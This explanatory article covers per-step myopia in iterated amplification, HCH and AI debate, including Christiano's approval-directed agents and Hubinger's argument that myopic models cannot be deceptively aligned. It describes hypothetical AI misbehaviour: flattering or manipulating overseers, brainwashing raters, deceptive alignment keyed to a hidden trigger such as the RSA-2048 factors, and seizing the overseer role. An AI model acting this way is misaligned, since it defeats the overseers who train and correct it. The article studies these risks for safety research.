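# Per-step myopia in iterated amplification, HCH and AI debate

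## Amplification, HCH and debate, and what optimising one step means

In AI safety research, *myopia* means short-sightedness, either in how an AI system chooses its outputs or in how its developers train it. *Myopia*, a topic entry on the web forum LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, describes a fully myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query or task and does not try to influence future outcomes. Although this would usually count as a defect elsewhere in engineering, several proposals for training AI systems that humans cannot fully check deliberately require it. The strictest version of this requirement is *per-step myopia*, which means that the system should optimise its present output and never accept a worse one to gain more reward later.

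The proposals are iterated amplification, an idealised process called HCH that one version of amplification approaches, and debate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was at OpenAI in 2018, helped develop all three. They start from the problem of giving a machine learning system a training signal, which is a measure of how well it is doing. A program can provide this by scoring a game of Go, or a person can provide it by labelling images. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point to tasks where neither method works, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do these jobs nor tell whether somebody else has done them well. Developers could in principle wait to see how things turn out, but training would be slow if each result took years to arrive. They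 therefore use a quick proxy, such as how satisfied users report being, and an agent that maximises the proxy may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

In some of that manipulation, the system does something now that earns little and benefits from it later. Myopia is meant to deal with this case.

### Steps, episodes and the discount rate

A *step* is one output that receives its own feedback, such as a robot's action or an answer to a question. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) end a step whenever a reward arrives or the environment sends back a response that the system could react to. By that definition, a long document is one step if nobody responds until the system has finished it. An *episode* is a run of steps after which training resets. For a chess program it would naturally be one game, and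 for a chatbot one conversation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives both examples in his report *Scheming AIs* and warns that calling a natural-looking unit an episode does not guarantee that training stops rewarding planning beyond the end of it.

In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, an action normally gets credit for the reward at its own step and also for rewards that follow. How much the later ones count depends on a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), which this literature calls the *discount rate*. An action at step 1 receives the credit

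r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

up to the end of the episode, where r₁ is the reward at step 1, r₂ the reward at step 2, and so on. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full. With γ = 0 everything after r₁ drops out. (Economists use the term the other way round: for them a discount rate of zero puts full weight on the future.)

Suppose an AI system advises someone on a business plan over two steps, and that person, the *overseer*, scores each reply. The scores here are invented. If the system points out a serious flaw at the first step, the overseer is slightly annoyed and gives it 0.2. At the second step they fix the plan together, and the system gets 0.6. If the system instead flatters the overseer at the first step, it gets 0, but the flattery misleads the overseer about how well things are going, and the overseer gives it 1.0 at the second step.

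| First reply | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Credit with γ = 1 | Credit with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Flattery | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Summed over the episode (γ = 1), flattery scores 1.0 and honesty 0.8. Scored per step (γ = 0), flattery scores 0 and honesty 0.2. In general, honesty scores 0.2 + 0.6γ and flattery scores γ, so flattery scores higher only when γ is above 0.5. The misled overseer gives a reward of 1.0 at the second step whatever the value of γ, but with γ = 0 that reward reinforces only what the system did at the second step, not the flattery that made it possible.

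This protects only against schemes that need more than one step. If the overseer had enjoyed the praise and immediately given it 0.9, training with γ = 0 would have reinforced flattery too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which also optimises one step at a time, cannot stop a chatbot from choosing individual responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones.

A system with *per-episode myopia* considers the rest of the present episode but ignores every later one, so it flatters in the business-plan example. Abram Demski's *IID vs Myopia* separates myopia from episodic training, which he had earlier conflated with it. ("IID" stands for "independent and identically distributed", roughly the assumption that one episode has no bearing on the next.) In an episodic setting, strategies that reach across episodes bring no benefit, so a learner loses no reward by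 ignoring them. It can lose reward by ignoring later steps within an episode, as in the flattery case, where it gives up 0.2.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

*Myopic training* is training with γ = 0, so that only a step's own feedback reinforces it. A trained model has *myopic cognition* if it does not choose its outputs for their later consequences. Much of the dispute over these proposals comes from people confusing claims about training with claims about the model. One can establish that training is myopic by reading the training procedure and checking that no later reward reaches the update for an earlier output, but establishing that cognition is myopic would require knowing how the model arrives at its outputs. The 2021 essay *Open Problems with Myopia* says that it was still unclear precisely what myopic cognition is, and that myopic training might produce it but is not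 sufficient for it.

Carlsmith gives a simple example of the gap, in which a model is trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of getting the most coins in ten minutes or the goal of getting the most coins over all time, and both may earn the same reward within the window. As long as they do, training that only rewards coins collected in those ten minutes doesn't directly push the model towards or away from the longer-term goal.

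Coherent behaviour over a long stretch does not by itself show that a model plans for later reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) can still write coherent paragraphs.

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a toy environment to illustrate the worrying kind of far-sightedness. An agent can press a button that gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next, or leave it alone. An agent that gives no weight to later episodes presses the button, while one that holds off gives up 1 now to avoid losing 10 later. The essay treats holding off as a simple analogue of deception, because a deceptive system also sacrifices reward now for reward later. The researchers would therefore like an agent that reliably presses the button.

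### Outer, inner and deceptive alignment

A training scheme can go wrong because developers chose a bad objective, or because the trained model pursues something other than the objective they chose. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the names *outer alignment* and *inner alignment* for these two problems. They reserved inner alignment for models that run their own search towards an internal goal. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) frames outer alignment as the question of whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimise the objective, and inner alignment as the question of how the training procedure can guarantee that the model will be trying to do so.

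The 2019 paper illustrates an inner failure with a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things therefore score identically in training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent that learned to seek red things will navigate competently to the wrong place, even though nothing was wrong with the reward. The flattery example is an outer failure because the reward itself is at fault. Flattery earns a higher total rating over the episode, so a model that faithfully pursued the ratings would flatter.

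*Deceptive alignment* is an inner alignment failure in which the model has learned the training objective well enough to optimise for it, but does so only as a means to some other aim. It behaves well in training because this serves that aim, and it may stop once good behaviour no longer does, so watching it in training would reveal very little. On the face of it, only a model that weighs later consequences would have reason to behave this way, which is why a guarantee of myopic cognition would be so useful to safety researchers. Setting γ to zero changes the objective, and so bears directly on outer alignment, but whether it also shapes the model's cognition is contested.

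### One round of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification builds a training signal for a large task out of human judgement on smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. Call the human expert H and the model in training M. One round on that question goes like this:

1. The training process draws the question: how should we defend this network?
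2. H cannot answer it whole but can split it, and asks what attacks could hit the servers, what attacks could hit the routers, and how the two kinds of attack might interact.
3. A copy of M answers each subquestion.
4. H reads the subanswers and writes an answer to the original question.
5. M trains on the original question paired with H's final answer, and so learns to produce such answers directly, with no human and no splitting.

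Hubinger writes *Amp(M)* for the procedure in the middle of this loop, in which a human answers a question with access to the model M. "Amp" is short for amplification, because the copies of M let the human do more than they could alone.

The process then draws another question, now with a slightly better M inside Amp(M). At first M answers at random and is no help to H, so M can learn only what H can answer unaided, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Once M can handle those questions, H can combine several of its answers to answer a harder question, which M then learns to answer too. Christiano and colleagues describe M as chasing a moving target. At each point Amp(M) should be modestly smarter than M alone. The method depends on this gap, because if a person working with several copies of M could do no better than a single copy, M would have nothing further to learn.

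People are slow and expensive, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict H's decisions (which subquestion to ask, how to combine the answers), and this predictor stands in for H when they generate M's training data. Their experiments involved no humans. A hand-written algorithm split up the questions in five toy tasks, one of which was finding the distance between two points in a graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges. M learned the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples, but it took about twice the computation per question. These results are decent evidence that the loop can be stable but, as Christiano and colleagues say, no evidence that people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

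How M learns from Amp(M) is a separate design choice. In *imitative amplification*, M is trained to copy the answer Amp(M) would give. In *approval-based amplification*, M gives its own answer, Amp(M) rates it, and M is trained to maximise the rating, which is close to Christiano's older idea of the approval-directed agent. In both cases, answering one question is a complete step with its own feedback, so per-step myopia fits amplification naturally.

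### HCH

One can describe the theoretical end point of imitative amplification without mentioning a model. If M copied Amp(M) perfectly, then H, on consulting M, would in effect consult another H who could also consult M, and so on. Christiano named the result HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". One can picture it as a tree in which, for example, a person receives a question and passes three subquestions to three people, each of whom passes on three more. At four levels the tree holds 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 people, and at ten levels 29,524.

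Nobody could assemble a deep tree of this kind, and Hubinger notes that training would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. HCH is still useful because it gives imitative amplification a fixed target that people can argue about before anyone builds the system. The outer alignment question for imitative amplification is whether HCH is safe, and since the tree contains only humans, the answer depends on who they are and what policy they follow. Approval-based amplification does not in general lead to HCH. Its tree has rating-maximising models between the humans, and Hubinger thinks a guarantee about such a tree would be much harder to get.

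### The basic debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, strengthen the overseer by having two AI systems debate each other. Both debaters see a question and state an answer each, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater trains to maximise its chance of winning.

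Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passport services but can still reach a sound verdict, because each debater has a reason to produce facts that undermine the other's case. This depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie in the debate game, a claim that Irving and colleagues state openly and treat as an empirical question for any particular setting.

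The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments and leaves out many considerations, such as the beaches or the temperature in Alaska in February. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii midway loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare the debate to a single game of Go. An amateur can learn something from the game about which of two professionals is stronger, even without being able to evaluate the moves.

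To show how far one path might go, "AI safety via debate" borrows from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. The paper replaces the judge with a fast checking program J. If one system proposes an answer x to a question q and nobody replies, debate can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that J(q, x) accepts?", the class known as NP. With one rebuttal the form becomes "is there an x such that, for every reply y, J(q, x, y) accepts?", which covers more. Each further exchange adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Debates whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question reach the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

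A debate over how many primes lie below some enormous limit shows the mechanism. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on, until the two disagree about a single number that the judge can check. The result assumes optimal play by both sides, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve all of PSPACE.

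Researchers still use much the same format. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters argue for assigned, opposing statements over three rounds, and a judge picks the winner. Neither debater may concede.

### An overseer with AI help, and a reason to influence it

In both amplification and debate, a human remains in charge of the feedback, and AI helps that human judge better than they could alone. In amplification, copies of M help by answering subquestions independently. Christiano and colleagues observe that in debate, the debaters answer the subquestions, and each is trained to defend a particular answer to the main question. HCH is the limit of this idea, where the helpers are an unbounded supply of further humans.

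The overseer now depends on the systems that the overseer's feedback trains, so a model that looked far enough ahead could learn to manipulate the overseer at the expense of answering the question. Flattery is a crude way to do this. Hubinger mentions a subtler one for amplification, in which a far-sighted M might make its output simpler, and so less useful, to make the human who consults it easier to predict. Without lying, M would imitate Amp(M) a little worse today but find the imitation easier later, when the human had less useful output to work from. Training with γ = 0 doesn't reward M for that later gain. A far-sighted debater might similarly lose one debate on purpose to win the judge's trust for the next, though Irving and colleagues argue that optimal play has no use for such strategies because the debates are zero-sum. Approval-based amplification is the most exposed, since M gains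 directly by fooling the person who rates it, and it can do some of the fooling within a single answer, where a shorter horizon offers no protection.

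## Approval of single actions and how it grew into iterated amplification

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay written in December 2014, four years before the amplification paper, Christiano imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent picks the action it expects to best serve an objective of its own.

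Arthur usually predicts Hugh's rating instead of asking for it, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can have resources that the real one lacks, such as a very long time to think, a staff of assistants or the benefit of hindsight. Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions than a human supervisor normally would. If Arthur plays chess, Hugh might rate each choice about which line of play to explore next, as well as the final move.

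Arthur compares ratings for the present action and ignores ratings it might receive later, which amounts to γ = 0, but Hugh may look as far ahead as he likes. Christiano advises him to rate action *a* above action *b* if he expects *a* to have better consequences, so any foresight the pair has comes from Hugh's ratings. MONA used the same division of labour in 2025. In an interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind, Filan (2025) introduces MONA as optimising actions myopically against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

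Christiano also shows that a poorly chosen rating scale can make Arthur reckless. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can fix this by rating each mistake according to how bad it is. With invented ratings of 0.995 for needless caution and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, staying put has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for driving. Hugh could also withhold a high rating if Arthur crosses without knowing that the bridge is safe.

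### Learning approval from examples

Christiano considers several ways for Arthur to obtain the predicted rating. The easiest case assumes a question-answering system that understands ordinary language, which Arthur could simply ask what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought. In the hardest case, Arthur has only a learning algorithm that takes labelled examples and predicts new labels. It works like this:

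1. At time T, Arthur has a probabilistic model of its observations and of a function approval[T](a), which gives the rating for each action *a* at that time.
2. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval[T](a).
3. Arthur records what its sensors show next.
4. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions that Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its model.

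If Arthur is clever enough, it will work out that approval[T](a) means whatever Hugh later types in. Christiano still claims that Arthur will not try to manipulate Hugh's judgements, and contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximise the reward signal it expects.

A critic asked Christiano about this: if an argument existed that would change Hugh's values and make him rate Arthur highly, why wouldn't Arthur present it, as a version of AIXI that cared only about the next reward would? Christiano's answer depends on four ratings, and the table gives invented values for them.

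| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh once manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0 |
| Manipulate Hugh | 0.1 | 1.0 |

One-step AIXI considers how its action affects both Hugh and the rating he gives. It manipulates Hugh because a manipulated Hugh would give it 1.0, while an unchanged Hugh would give it 0.8 for doing nothing. Arthur estimates the probability *p* that Hugh will have been manipulated by the time he enters his ratings, and holds *p* fixed while comparing actions. Doing nothing then has an expected rating of 0.8(1 − *p*), and manipulating has 0.1(1 − *p*) + *p*. When *p* is near 0, Arthur leaves Hugh alone. Manipulating has the higher expected rating only when *p* exceeds about 0.41.

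However, *p* depends partly on what Arthur expects itself to do. Whether it expects to leave Hugh alone or to manipulate him, it will do what it expects. Christiano acknowledged that such a belief could become a self-fulfilling prophecy and that it was hard to know which way a real system would go. An outsider could also exploit the design by taking Hugh's place and then retroactively approving whatever actions helped the takeover. The original claim is therefore weaker than it sounds. Arthur has no built-in incentive to change its judge, but the rule it follows still allows it to.

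One-step AIXI is as myopic as an agent can be, and it still manipulates Hugh, so per-step myopia does not protect him here. Christiano put more weight on two other precautions. Developers can keep each action too small to contain a whole attack, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if he were asked about the action *instead of* Arthur taking it, so that the action cannot influence its own rating. Christiano thought learning from examples might be fine with appropriate caution, but he would not have used it where the stakes were high.

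### What approval was supposed to buy

Christiano favors approval largely because designers make mistakes. A goal-directed system may never correct a wrong goal, a bad method for making decisions or bad starting assumptions about the world, a problem he calls *lock-in*. An approval-directed agent commits its designers to very little, because when something unforeseen comes up, it does what Hugh would approve of then. It can even change its own reasoning, or its overseer, if Hugh approves. One reader objected that a manipulator would only need to persuade Hugh once to hand over the role of overseer, which would be much easier than influencing all his later decisions.

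He also expects approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially, Arthur becomes careless, and somebody will probably notice the problem and fix it. But a system pursuing a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who would correct it.

Another advantage is that nobody has to evaluate the whole future. In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after the first essay, Christiano defines V(a) as the extent to which the human operator would consider action *a* good upon reflection, and asks how much reflection that takes. To judge possible futures directly, people might have to settle every open question about what kind of society they want over billions of years, whereas to judge one of the AI's actions they need to know only what the AI knows. He imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which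 contains a diamond. The overseer can judge the choice without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to contain it given the AI's evidence and the time the AI has to think.

Christiano thinks that much of what researchers call *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to accept correction, follows almost immediately if an agent chooses actions it predicts its user would approve of. An agent needs little intelligence to predict that its user would disapprove of it dismantling their brain to learn their preferences more accurately. An agent told to shut down will do so if it predicts that its user would rate shutting down highly, even if it believes it could be more useful by staying on.

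Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate what a user would tell them to do and systems that learn which actions a user would prefer. He called this wider family *act-based agents*. All of them serve the user's short-term preferences, meaning what the user would prefer on reflection rather than on first impulse. A forum comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In this example, the long-term preference is to win the game, the short-term preference is the move the neural network suggests at once, and the short-term preference on reflection is the move chosen after searching through many continuations. Christiano was not sure where to draw the line between short-term and long-term preferences. A chess player may have preferences about castling, keeping a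 bishop, winning the game and living a fulfilling life, and he did not know where along that range the safety benefits disappear.

His argument for the safety of the whole family uses a picture of a crater. The correct interpretation of human preferences is in the middle, surrounded by a wide area of interpretations that are merely good enough. An agent with any interpretation in that area asks the user what to do and does not manipulate them, so the remaining errors can be corrected. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed.

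Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of optimistic alignment plans, did not accept this. He argued that a system that predicts humans might generalise that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, fill in a slightly wrong notion of utility, and conclude that killing the user is the approved action. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, so the question is how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad. Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the crater picture for actions close to what people ordinarily do, but expected trouble once a system optimises over all possible actions and reaches strange ones. His objection is serious for Arthur in particular, because Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating. If the predictions are badly wrong for just a few unusual actions, Arthur may pick one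 of those. None of the three had experimental evidence for his view.

### The weaker of Arthur and Hugh

Arthur takes only actions that look good to both itself and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever of them is less capable. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh would consider a blunder even after long thought, Arthur will not play it, though a chess program that simply tried to win would. Christiano calls this limit a serious problem, but one that developers can discover and fix by trial and error.

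He says act-based agents are limited to the foresight of their users. This is partly why they are robust, but it also means that users have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines. He thinks this is more achievable than it sounds, because the user can take a few days over a decision that the AI makes in seconds, and can use any available technology, including other act-based agents.

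Those other agents can include Arthur itself. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano proposes that Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then help oversee one slightly smarter still. Hugh also oversees the copy of Arthur that assists him, and can consult another copy to do so. In principle this creates an infinite regress before Arthur has acted even once, but in practice the process unfolds over time. Each time Arthur proposes an action, there is some probability that the system asks the real Hugh to evaluate it, and his answers are used to train a model of his judgement. As Arthur improves, so does the overseer who produces its training data. Christiano thinks the process is ultimately limited by the available technology rather than by Hugh's own ability.

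By March 2017 this had become the loop of iterated amplification. Training an agent A on the judgements of a human H produces something fast but weaker than H because, as before, A can do only what H can judge and the learning algorithm can learn. Amplification is meant to make up for this loss. For example, H might spend an hour on one question and consult A thousands of times.

He gave an example of an acceptable cost. If training calls the overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, and each call costs as much as 1,000 runs, oversight adds 10% to the cost of training. Allowing another 10% for slower learning brings the total to 20%, which he said he would be happy with. He thought there was perhaps as much as a 50% chance that this basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents. He said the main technical uncertainty was whether the agents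 would stay safe in situations unlike their training.

The loop can run as a sequence of separate agents, each overseeing its successor, or with one agent that both learns and helps to judge. Christiano expected the single-agent version to be more practical, but worried that A might manipulate the reward in a way that rewards further manipulation, which could then sustain itself. To prevent this, H could sometimes judge without A's help, or consult an older copy of A. The problem can arise even if every action receives its own rating, because the agent helps to produce its own feedback.

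When Christiano collected his writing as the online sequence *Iterated Amplification*, he put the posts on approval-directed agents and bootstrapping before those on the scheme. He wrote that the basic intuitions in the earlier posts were considerably more informal than the scheme but might matter more.

### Search, gradient descent and brainwashing

In the 2014 essay, Christiano was doubtful about building Arthur by *black-box search*, in which a program tries out many candidate agents and keeps those that behave well, without looking inside them. Developers now build AI systems in a similar way. He argued that data on human approval are scarce, that such a search gives no control over an agent's internal workings, and that an agent which maximises reported approval in tests may not do so elsewhere, just as evolution did not make humans reliable maximisers of reproductive fitness. Researchers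 now call the last of these an inner alignment problem.

Christiano later changed his mind. In a note added to the essay, he said that developers could probably build approval-directed agents from powerful black-box search or from stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments. *Concrete approval-directed agents* accordingly starts by assuming a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning. Christiano did not rebut the three earlier reasons in the note, and he said his priority was either to handle this setting or to find out exactly what stood in the way. So it was still an open question for him whether a trained network would be approval-directed on the inside.

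One reader of the essay raised another, simpler objection to systems that search over actions. Suppose a computer could simulate Hugh perfectly. For each action Arthur could take, the program shows a simulated Hugh a description of it, and he turns a dial to indicate his approval. Arthur then takes the action with the highest reading. The reader said that, given enough candidates, the search will find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

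Christiano replied that it would find such a sequence only if it searched over sequences and had Hugh approve each one as a whole. A search over individual actions would look only for ones that Hugh approves of. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are 3.2 million five-step sequences, but choosing each step separately involves only 100 candidates in total, and each description Hugh reads is a fifth as long. He added that the brainwashing would happen when Hugh read the description. The program would have selected the sequence for its effect on a reader, not for doing damage when Arthur carried it out.

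This helps as long as actions are small. If one action is a long essay, the search again covers an enormous number of candidates, any of which might mislead Hugh. Christiano conceded that even with a dumb process for generating actions, a long enough search will find some that Hugh misjudges. He said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the actions, and described this as the idea behind iterated amplification. He had already admitted in "Abstract approval-direction" that a system trained on real people's ratings might produce actions so heavily optimised that viewing them would distort a person's judgement. He noted that some researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

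The 2014 essay had suggested making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as another defence. Arthur would then not look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of his doing so. One commenter complained that this only moves the errors down a level. Christiano later said that internal approval was not really relevant to AI built with roughly present-day methods, which leaves small actions and a strong overseer as the main defences.

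Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, thinks that no version of iterated amplification would work very well, but wants to rescue approval-direction, the idea it grew out of. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the scheme.) Following Demski, he thinks approval-direction is appealing because of when the human does the judging. An agent that maximises a human's eventual evaluation has a reason to brainwash the human. But if the human evaluates the agent's plans now, a plan to brainwash them gets a low score and the agent drops it.

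Byrnes takes two problems from Demski's account. No human could inspect the billions or trillions of plans an AI would consider, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the human, whose judgments may differ from the human's. The substitute also has to evaluate plans that the human would not understand, such as research in an undiscovered branch of physics, which brings back the limit Christiano admitted in 2014. Byrnes does not claim to have solved either problem, but he thinks human pride shows that the basic mechanism is possible. Someone who admires an honest friend usually won't trick that friend into thinking they are honest too, even if they are sure it would work, because they can imagine what the friend would think of the plan.

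### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy tasks, using a script in place of the human. In each task, M received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them. The number of calls to the script matters because each call would take a person's time in a real application.

| Task | Question for M | How the script splits it | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
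| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 rounds of a fixed shuffle? | Ask about half the rounds, then about the same number again from there | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition and ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group containing this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
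| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What does a function add up to over all strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The shuffling task shows how M can become more capable than the script. To find where an item ends up after 20 rounds, the script queries M for its position after 10, then queries M again for where an item starting from that position would be after another 10. The script can look up the result of a single round directly, so it can work out two or three rounds without M. M learns those answers first, and the script can then use them to work out four to seven rounds, and so on up to 63. Having the script call itself instead of M would have been inefficient in every task, whereas the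 trained M answers directly.

Errors can build up during training. M was always somewhat less accurate than Amp(M), which it was copying. Amp(M) was in turn slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than M was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. These losses were small enough for the method to solve all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues raised the difficulty only when M matched at least 85% of its training answers. They also used an average of recent versions of M inside Amp(M), which early experiments suggested made training more stable.

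M was trained by supervised learning, with each question-answer pair as a separate example. It therefore received no credit for making later questions easier, and the training was myopic per step without anyone having to set a discount rate.

For the same reason, the experiments could not test whether myopia makes a system safer. Christiano and colleagues did not train a comparison model that received credit for later results. M also had little opportunity to misbehave, since the script followed fixed rules and M could not manipulate it. High accuracy on shortest paths is equally compatible with a model that considers only the present question and with one that has longer-term aims but no use for them in this setting.

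M also learned only by imitation, so it had no rating to maximise. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from Amp(M) and train M to maximise it, which is much closer to the setup with Arthur and Hugh. They left that version to future work.

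## Hubinger's case for a model that imitates HCH one answer at a time

In Christiano's designs, myopia came mostly from rating one action at a time. Evan Hubinger, who worked on related problems at OpenAI in 2019 and later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, aimed directly for myopia as a property of the trained model's thinking. He argued that such a model could not be deceptively aligned, and hoped that an overseer could check for myopia more easily than for honesty.

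### A property to look for inside the model

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training, so developers learn little from testing it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) illustrates this with an example from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a huge number known to be the product of two primes, which nobody had found when Hubinger was writing. A deceptive model could misbehave only when its input contains those primes, which it can check by multiplying them. Testers can't write such an input without knowing the primes, but somebody may publish them one day, and the model could then misbehave.

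Testing gives limited assurance even about a model that is not deceptive and only fails at random. Suppose each step has the same unknown chance of failure, every possible failure rate was equally likely beforehand, and all *m* training steps succeeded. The chance of at least one failure in the next *n* steps is then n/(m + n + 1). After a million successful steps, that chance is about 50% for the next million steps and about 1% for the next ten thousand. Hubinger calls the assumption about failure rates conservative, since one might reasonably expect failures to be rare.

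In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Hubinger, posting as evhub, looked for a property that an overseer could verify by inspecting the model instead of trying every input. He asked which property would be easiest to train and verify, provided that every high-scoring model with that property was safe. Christiano had proposed the corrigibility of act-based agents, but Hubinger did not see how an overseer could recognise this inside a network.

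Myopia looked more promising to Hubinger. He imagined a model that plans using an internal representation of the world. If the model is myopic, its planning can take account of the question it is given but does not try to improve anything beyond the answer. He thought this kind of one-way restriction might be fairly common. For example, an agent that wants accurate beliefs about the weather changes its beliefs to fit the weather without trying to change the weather itself.

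In the 2020 survey, Hubinger defines a myopic model as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how close the output is to what HCH would say. A non-myopic model chooses outputs for their consequences.

Myopia in this sense is different from having a short time horizon. One reader of evhub's post objected that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in the first half-second if this helped it in the next half. By the 2020 definition that system isn't myopic, because it chooses actions for their consequences, even if those consequences come within a second. A model that writes a fifty-year plan can be myopic, provided it writes the plan because HCH would have written it.

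Hubinger argues that a deceptively aligned model must expect to gain something by cooperating now and defecting later. A model that only compares its present answer with a fixed standard would not expect this gain, so it would not be deceptively aligned.

Hubinger did not think myopia was enough for safety, because the standard could be bad or the model could have learned the wrong one. He proposed combining myopia with a task whose objective is already safe, and with *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. A myopic model might also search for a policy to carry out and find one that is not myopic, so he suggested that the overseer check that any such search also required the policies it produced to be myopic.

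### Copying an answer and winning approval

Hubinger preferred the task of imitative amplification, in which the human H writes an answer without seeing the model M's answer to the whole question. A program measures the distance between the two answers, and training reduces it. In approval-based amplification, H reads M's answer before rating it.

These two training signals lead to different limits. Write H(q; M) for the answer that H gives to question *q* with M's help, and suppose that training works perfectly in every round. Then imitation gives

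M₁(q) = H(q; M₀)

M₂(q) = H(q; M₁)

and so on. M₁ is itself just H with M₀'s help, so M₂ is a human consulting humans who consult M₀. Each further round pushes the original model one level deeper, until in the limit only humans are left, which is HCH.

For approval, write R(q, a; M) for the rating H gives to answer *a* with M's help. Perfect training then gives

M₁(q) = the answer *a* with the highest R(q, a; M₀)

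M₂(q) = the answer *a* with the highest R(q, a; M₁)

Here, a search for the top-rated answer remains at every level, so substituting one line into the other does not remove the model. The newest model, at the top of the tree, maximises the approval of a human who consults an older model, which maximised the approval of a human who consulted a still older one, and so on.

Hubinger calls an objective *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that satisfies it perfectly is at least trying to do what people want. He thinks imitative amplification has a strong claim to meeting this standard, because its optimum is HCH, a tree of people whose instructions the developers can write. He hopes that all the optimisation in HCH would then come from those people rather than, for example, from ideas that spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. By contrast, he considers it extremely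 likely that the models in the approval-based tree could game human approval.

To try to turn approval back into imitation, one could ask H to write an answer first and then rate M's answer by how close it is to H's own. The survey mentions this as a possible way to recover HCH. Hubinger had earlier doubted that it would solve the problem, because H would still read M's answer before rating it, and that might change what H counts as close.

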